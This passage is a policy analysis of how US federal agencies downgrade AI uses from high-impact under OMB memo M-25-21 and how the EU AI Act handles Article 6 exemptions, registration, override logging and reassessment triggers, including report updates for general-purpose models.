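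In a fourth ruling, in July 2026, DHS lowered the impact level of its "Consular Consolidated Database" use. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS explained that the tool is an advanced search function for data on visa applicants and not a principal basis for any decision. But officers use it when they screen applications, and it relies on facial recognition to detect fraud. A false match could cast suspicion on an honest applicant, so the description "search function" is too broad to settle the impact level.

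Each of these reasons relies on a fact that could change, which the agency should store with the ruling.

| Use | Fact the ruling relies on | Change that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | The tool outputs only addresses | It starts to suggest or rank people |
| Notices about separated children | The tool only extracts data | Staff stop reading the original notices |
| Reports about children's safety | The tool does not rank reports | Staff use its output to choose what to read first |
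| Visa applicant search | The tool only finds records | Officers treat a facial match as evidence of fraud |

In three of the four cases, the change would be in how staff work. Software that monitors only the AI system would not detect it, so somebody has to ask the staff from time to time.

### How much influence makes a principal basis

All four rulings rest on the claim that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision. This is the most common reason across the government, and Brookings found it in more than half of the 32 downgrades. The test predates M-25-21, since the Biden memo's definitions already used the phrase "principal basis".

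Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the test "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the test makes little technical sense because AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

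The test is especially hard to apply when software selects what a person sees. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* describes a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. Under the Biden memo, DHS considered the system not to affect rights because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. But the system is meant to start the events that lead to a person's detention. Human review also cannot correct the error when the system misses someone, because the agent has no alert to review.

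M-25-21 partly answers this objection. It provides that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review of the output is not a sufficient reason to rule that a use is not high-impact. Just Security also points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision. On that reading, a decision can have several principal bases, and an agency cannot exclude a use merely by showing that officers also consider other evidence.

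There is still a good case for the test. Friedler's question is easier to answer, but the answer would nearly always be yes, because even software that transcribes an interview, searches a case file or corrects a letter is part of the decision-making process. If all such software needed an impact assessment and an appeals procedure, agencies would have less time to test the tools that can do real harm, and staff might start to fill in the forms without much thought. Agencies also still label many uses high-impact under the test. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave that label to 215 of its 367 uses, and 85% of the riskier uses that Brookings matched kept an equivalent label.

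Agencies also apply the test differently, which is the larger problem. The VA's high-impact uses include one called "Summarization of Clinical Data", and the Department of Labor's only high-impact use removes personal information from documents. Yet HHS ruled that a tool that extracts facts from reports about children in possible danger was not high-impact. The details may justify these differences, but a reader could not have predicted them from the inventories alone.

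Agencies could measure a tool's influence on decisions instead of asserting it. Suppose HHS gave the same 200 old reports to three teams and asked each to mark the urgent ones. Teams A and B work without the tool and disagree on 10 reports, which is the normal variation between people. Team C uses the tool and disagrees with team A on 40. The extra 30 reports, or 15% of the total, are a rough measure of how much the tool changes decisions. HHS could also plant errors in the tool's output and count how many the staff notice.

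Such a test would also show whether human review is effective, as it often was when Allegheny County's hotline staff saw faulty scores.

### Labels that changed around the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or stop using the AI. OMB told them in its guidance to update their inventories around that date. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of the new inventories with the old ones.

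The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates the first release to 10 February and a later version to 7 April, four days after the deadline. An EPA spokesperson said the agency routinely checks the status of AI uses, but did not explain this change.

The Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It did not respond to FedScoop. The timing looks bad because each new label removed a duty that had just come into force. But the new labels may be correct. A general office assistant is unlikely to be a high-impact use, and OMB's guidance treats AI tools in word processors as so common that agencies can report them collectively. A deadline can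 also prompt people to recheck labels they chose in a hurry.

A published reason would help readers tell a correction from an evasion. It should state whether the AI changed, staff now use it differently, or the first label was wrong. If only the deadline changed, someone outside the programme should approve the lower level before the safeguards end.

Agencies also retired some uses or moved them back to pre-deployment instead of relabelling them. The VA completed the safeguard information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The State Department retired one. These can be good outcomes, since the memo tells agencies to stop using AI that lacks the required safeguards. A move back to pre-deployment is harder to judge, because staff may go on using a tool after its official status changes.

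NASA made its changes before the deadline. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, "but after thorough assessment they did not meet the criteria". NASA now has one high-impact use among 425. Dooren said that most of its AI is still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. She also said that every use had gone through an impact assessment, which is more than the memo requires for uses that an agency rules out. Her statement did not name the three uses or give the facts behind the decision, so outsiders cannot judge whether the assessments were right.

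### What agencies must publish

Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must answer nine more questions in the inventory, covering testing, the impact assessment, likely effects, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback. If the agency rules that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, it need only summarise the ruling and the reason. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit policy group, complained to FedScoop that the HHS justifications were only two sentences long.

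Agencies often leave out information even about uses they label high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required answers. Of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counts only 16 with an established appeals process and 317 with no answer to the question about appeals. Many of those blanks are legitimate, because agencies must answer the questions only for fully deployed uses.

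Lowering a system's risk level can also remove information that was already public. In its July 2026 update, DHS changed a Customs and Border Protection AI use, "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity", from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It published no reason and erased the answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, told FedScoop that when DHS lowers a system's risk level, "the file gets thinner". A proper audit trail would have kept the old level and answers visible.

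The same update removed the safeguard answers for ICE's licence plate reader. DHS had moved that tool back to the pilot stage without explanation, although it had been in operation since September 2025. The answers had only read "in progress", so removing them lost little information, but the entry no longer shows that the safeguard work was unfinished.

DHS raised one use to high-impact, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called "Answer Engine". It gave no reason for this change either, but described most of the safeguards. Bowman took this as evidence that reclassification can work. DHS also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding.

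### Rulings for a whole class of uses

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the advice works much like a downward policy override, although it appears to be non-binding.

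OPM's advice can make agencies more consistent, which individual rulings have not done. But the word "supports" covers very different tools. One program might check that an application is complete, while another scores candidates, which influences whom a manager interviews. ICE labelled a tool of the second kind high-impact before retiring it in 2026. An agency that relies on the advice should still record what its tool produces and how managers use the result.

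Outside reviewers have begun to examine uses that agencies never labelled high-impact. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline, although the memo's list includes AI that decides applications for federal loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and for an AI governance board. A review of written rulings alone would have missed this agency, because officials write a ruling only when they treat a use as presumed high-impact.

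## The European Union: exempting a listed AI system and reopening the decision

In the European Union, the company that makes an AI system usually decides whether a listed use is high-risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls this company the provider, and an organisation that uses the system the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless its provider exempts it under Article 6. Like a ruling by an American agency, an exemption is a downward override of a risk level set by a list. It removes duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

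### Four conditions and a bar on profiling

A provider may exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. How much influence is "material" is as open to argument as the American "principal basis" test. The Act narrows the argument by requiring at least one of four conditions:

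- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

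A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, their health or their behaviour. A tool like the PCRA, which predicts whether a person on probation will be arrested again, could therefore never be exempt. This rule is useful because an outsider can check what the software does more easily than how much it influences people. The American memo has no such rule, so an agency can argue that a scoring tool has too little influence to count.

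The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the conditions. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

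The draft is unclear about whether meeting one of the four conditions is enough to exempt a system. It says that providers need not assess risk separately from the conditions, and that a system can qualify even if some risks remain. But it also says that providers should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence decisions. A provider who relies on the first passage could exempt a tool that would not qualify under the second. The final version should state that a system that materially influences decisions cannot qualify, even if its task looks procedural.

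### Software that reads job applications

A hypothetical company sells employers a program that extracts each applicant's education and previous jobs from their CV and files them in a database that recruiters can search. Annex III lists AI intended for recruitment, including the analysis and filtering of job applications, so it covers this program. Having a recruiter make the final decision would not remove the program from the list, because human involvement does not change what the program is for.

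The European Commission's draft exempts almost exactly this kind of program as a narrow procedural task, but it mistakenly cites Article 6's condition on preparatory tasks. The error matters a little because providers must state publicly which condition they rely on.

The company then adds a feature that scores each applicant's suitability out of 100. The new version fails every condition:

- **Narrow procedural task:** a score is a judgement about the applicant, which goes beyond sorting.
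- **Improving completed work:** no recruiter has yet assessed the applicant.
- **Detecting patterns:** the program evaluates live applications and does not compare finished decisions with earlier ones.
- **Preparatory task:** the program produces a specific evaluation of the case, while a preparatory tool may supply only general information or structure.

The score would rule out an exemption anyway, because using personal data to predict how well someone would do the job is profiling. The company also can't exempt the reader by selling it and the scorer as two products, because the draft counts components that together influence a decision as one system.

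The draft also classifies many other recruitment tools.

| What the software does | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Audits past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Looks for inconsistent hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
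| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | Materially influences the decision |
| Sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk after background checks | High-risk | Profiles the applicants |
| Advises a candidate on how to improve their own CV | Not on the list | The candidate uses it, outside the employer's control |

The hardest distinction is between a search and a shortlist. The draft exempts a database of CVs that recruiters can search, but treats as high-risk a tool that takes criteria such as years of experience, searches websites and CV databases, and returns a shortlist of matching people. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years' experience" also gets a list of matching people. The final guidelines could distinguish the two by how the results are ordered, because a program that puts the "best" matches first has begun to evaluate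 people, while an alphabetical list of every match leaves the comparison to the recruiter.

An exempt tool's mistakes can still do harm. If the program fails to recognise a foreign degree, a search for graduates will miss the applicant who holds it, and the recruiter will have no reason to open the CV. The same problem arose with the American tool that extracts data from notices about separated children. The company could test for this problem by running 200 CVs with known contents through the program and counting how many qualified people each search misses. If the program missed 2% of people with domestic degrees and 15% of people with foreign ones, the company would struggle to argue that the program had no material influence on who gets an interview.

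### What the provider must write down

A provider must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's draft, the assessment should cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system is on the Annex III list
- which condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people

National authorities may ask for this document at any time. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale). The Act gives employers and job applicants no right to see the assessment. The draft only encourages buyers to check the exemption in the EU's public database.

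The four points in the draft would give a reviewer much more information than the two-sentence justifications in some American inventories. But they do not include test results, the name of whoever approved the exemption, or the changes that would end it. The CV reader's exemption depends on the program giving no scores and not ordering applicants by suitability. The company should record both facts and check them before each new release. Otherwise, a developer who adds a "best match" button may not know that it makes the product high-risk.

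Nobody outside the provider has to approve the exemption, and it has no expiry date. The provider also has a strong incentive to claim it, because the high-risk duties are expensive. Authorities and the public can therefore scrutinize the exemption only afterwards, and to do so they need to know that the exempted system exists.

### Keeping exempted systems on a public register

The original Act required providers to register exempted systems in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end this duty, while keeping the duty to document the assessment. Negotiators restored registration in a deal of 7 May 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the duty but deletes two items from the information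 that providers must enter:

- a short summary of the grounds for the exemption
- the EU countries where the system is available

The remaining items include the provider's contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, its status and the condition the provider relies on. The public could therefore learn that the invented CV reader is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why the company thinks it meets that condition. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a section of the database that the public cannot see.

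The case for ending registration was mainly about cost. Supporters argued that the provider of a system that poses no significant risk should not have to do paperwork meant for dangerous ones, and that authorities could still request the assessment. But this assumes the provider classified the system correctly, which the register helps others check. Authorities also need to know that a system exists before they can request its assessment.

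In recital 22 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the lawmakers accept part of each side's case. They call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but describe the shorter form as more proportionate. They were right to keep the register, but deleting the summary saves providers very little work. Providers must already write a full assessment, and summarising it would take perhaps another half an hour. A company worried about competitors could explain in a few sentences why its tool is harmless without disclosing how it works. American agencies must publish such a summary for each use they rule out.

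Deleting the list of countries also prevents a regulator in Portugal, for example, from using the database to find out which exempted systems are on sale there.

The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal as a whole for weakening key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

### How an authority can overturn an exemption

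Article 80 of the Act lets a market surveillance authority evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. The authority can use the EU database to choose what to check, and anyone who suspects a breach, including a rejected job applicant, may complain to it. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules within a set period. A provider that fails to do so faces a fine, as does one that misclassified the system on purpose to avoid the rules, even if it then complies.

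Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extends this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A hypothetical software company with 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €1.2 million, while one with a turnover of €2 billion would pay at most €60 million. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

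Proving that a provider misclassified a system on purpose will often be hard. A written assessment from before the launch is the best evidence for either side. If the provider wrote that its system "does not rank applicants" while advertising that it would find the top five, the contradiction would suggest intent. The European Commission's draft has a related rule for deciding what a system is for. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk level by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use.

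The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, generally supervises recruitment software built on a general-purpose model that the same company developed. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

None of these powers has yet been used against an exemption under Article 6, because the article does not apply to listed systems until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed it from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated. So there is no evidence yet of how often providers will claim the exemption or how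 often authorities will reject it.

### Overriding the output of a high-risk system

If the company keeps its suitability score and accepts that the program is high-risk, the Act regulates a different kind of override, in which a recruiter rejects the program's assessment of one applicant.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice if they tend to rely on it too much, and stop the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

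Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Neither article requires a recruiter to give a reason for an override, and Article 12 does not expressly require the log to show that an override happened. The log might show that the program ranked an applicant 48th out of 60, but not that a recruiter interviewed her anyway or why. An employer that keeps only the required records could not work out which recruiters' overrides led to good hires. EU law requires banks to do the equivalent analysis for loans.

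A duty to explain every override could discourage justified ones, as with the British immigration tool. But the software can record each override, the original output and the final decision without any work for the recruiter. The employer could then require a short reason for a random sample of all decisions, so that overriding the score takes the same effort as following it.

A record would also help when an applicant asks for an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and the main elements of that decision. Without a record made at the time, the employer would have to reconstruct the recruiter's reasons from memory.

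The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this in policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. The log must identify the people who checked the result. The extra work falls on those who accept a match, which makes sense because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

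### Changes that reopen the classification

The amended Act has several reassessment triggers, which apply to different kinds of system.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A substantial modification of a high-risk system | The provider must assess the system's compliance again |
| A new intended purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk | Whoever changed the purpose takes on the provider's duties |
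| A significant design change, after 2 December 2027, to a listed system already on the market by then | The high-risk rules begin to apply |
| A material change in the facts behind a company's binding promises to the AI Office | The AI Office may reopen the case |

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first compliance assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the Omnibus amendments marked. If the invented company extends its scorer from job applicants to decisions about which employees to dismiss, it changes the purpose and must assess the system again, even if the software stays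 the same. The same applies in Canada when a system's scope widens.

The words "foresee or plan" let a provider approve some changes in advance. A provider could state from the start that it will retrain its scorer every month on new data, and set limits for the results. Later versions within those limits would then need no new assessment. This would avoid twelve reassessments a year, though the provider should compare each version with the one it first assessed, not only with the previous month's. For recruitment software, the provider carries out the first assessment and any reassessment after a modification without an outside body.

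This trigger does not fit exempted systems well, because they never undergo a compliance assessment that a later change could invalidate. Their risk level depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider adds a ranking feature, the exemption no longer holds. If an employer or another software company turns the exempt CV reader into a ranking tool, Article 25 makes that organisation the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

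Under the Digital Omnibus, the original company must normally give the new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company clearly specified that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its software used to rank people, but it may leave an employer that becomes the new provider responsible for a system whose workings it cannot examine.

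A change in how people use the software is harder to detect. Recruiters might start to treat the order of search results as a ranking and never look beyond the first page. The provider has changed nothing, and the employer may not realise that it has given the software a new purpose. As with the American rulings, someone would have to ask the staff how they work. A provider could at least ask its customers about this once a year and keep the answers with its assessment.

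The rule for systems already on the market may have the largest effect. A private employer can keep using a CV scorer from before December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the scorer's design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The rule spares companies rebuilding old products, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements, including ones that would make the scorer fairer. An end date for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would remove most of that incentive.

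The best-drafted trigger for reopening a decision applies when a company ends an AI Office investigation by promising to change its conduct. The AI Office can make the promises binding and close the case, but may reopen it if the facts behind the decision change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The same three grounds would suit exemptions under Article 6. A provider would have to renew its assessment whenever a fact in it changed, and an authority could reopen an exemption without having to show that the company had deliberately misled anyone.

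A system's risk level can also change because the law changes. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it or, under stricter conditions, remove them. It can also add or modify the conditions for an exemption. A provider therefore needs to check its old assessments when the rules change, even if its product has not.

### Updating the risk report of a general-purpose model

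The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can write software or answer scientific questions. It calls them models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. These rules don't involve the Article 6 exemption. Developers must assess and reduce risks such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can show how they do this by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

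A developer that signs the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is very close to storing a sign-off with the facts it depends on, and it goes further than anything the Act requires for an exempted system.

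The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or more computing power for each answer.
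- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because better tests have become available.

The time allowed depends on the reason for the update.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer plans to release a change that triggers an update | Before the release |
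| The grounds for an update arise in another way | Within a reasonable time after the developer learns of them |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| The developer has confirmed an update | The AI Office gets access within five business days |

Suppose a developer considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable because its model cannot work for more than an hour without human help. Before releasing new tools that let the model work for a day, it must reassess the risks and update the report. If outside researchers find a way to make the existing model work for a day, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish the update. If it confirms the new report on Friday 4 December 2026, it must give the AI Office access by Friday 11 December.

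The deadline for deliberate changes is the strongest part of the scheme, because the new assessment comes before anyone is exposed to the risk. The deadline for discoveries is weaker, because a developer could take weeks to decide whether it has "reasonable grounds" and weeks more to write the update while people continue to use the model. The Code could require a short notice to the AI Office within a few days of a serious discovery, with the full analysis to follow.

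The Code does not require a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are the same as in the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has been through a full assessment. These exemptions meet much of the objection developers can raise, that a fixed cycle takes safety engineers away from their work to report on models whose risk has not changed. For models that keep changing, a fixed date is still a sensible backstop.

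Every updated report must include a version number, the date, and a log of what changed and why. These records let the AI Office see when a developer's view of a risk changed, whereas American agencies have edited their inventories without explanation. The public sees much less, because developers give the full reports only to the AI Office.

The developer still decides whether its own justification has failed, so it matters who in the company makes that decision. The Code requires signatories to assign separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, gives developers a checklist for assigning them. If the monitoring and assurance staff can start an update without the agreement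 of whoever launched the model, the company avoids NatWest's mistake of relying on the manager who most wanted to keep the customer.

The July 2025 triggers and deadlines still appear to apply in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not amend them, and the Commission treats the Code as current in its October report. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines. But following the Code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and as of October the Commission had not yet requested any for these models, according to the European Parliament's note.
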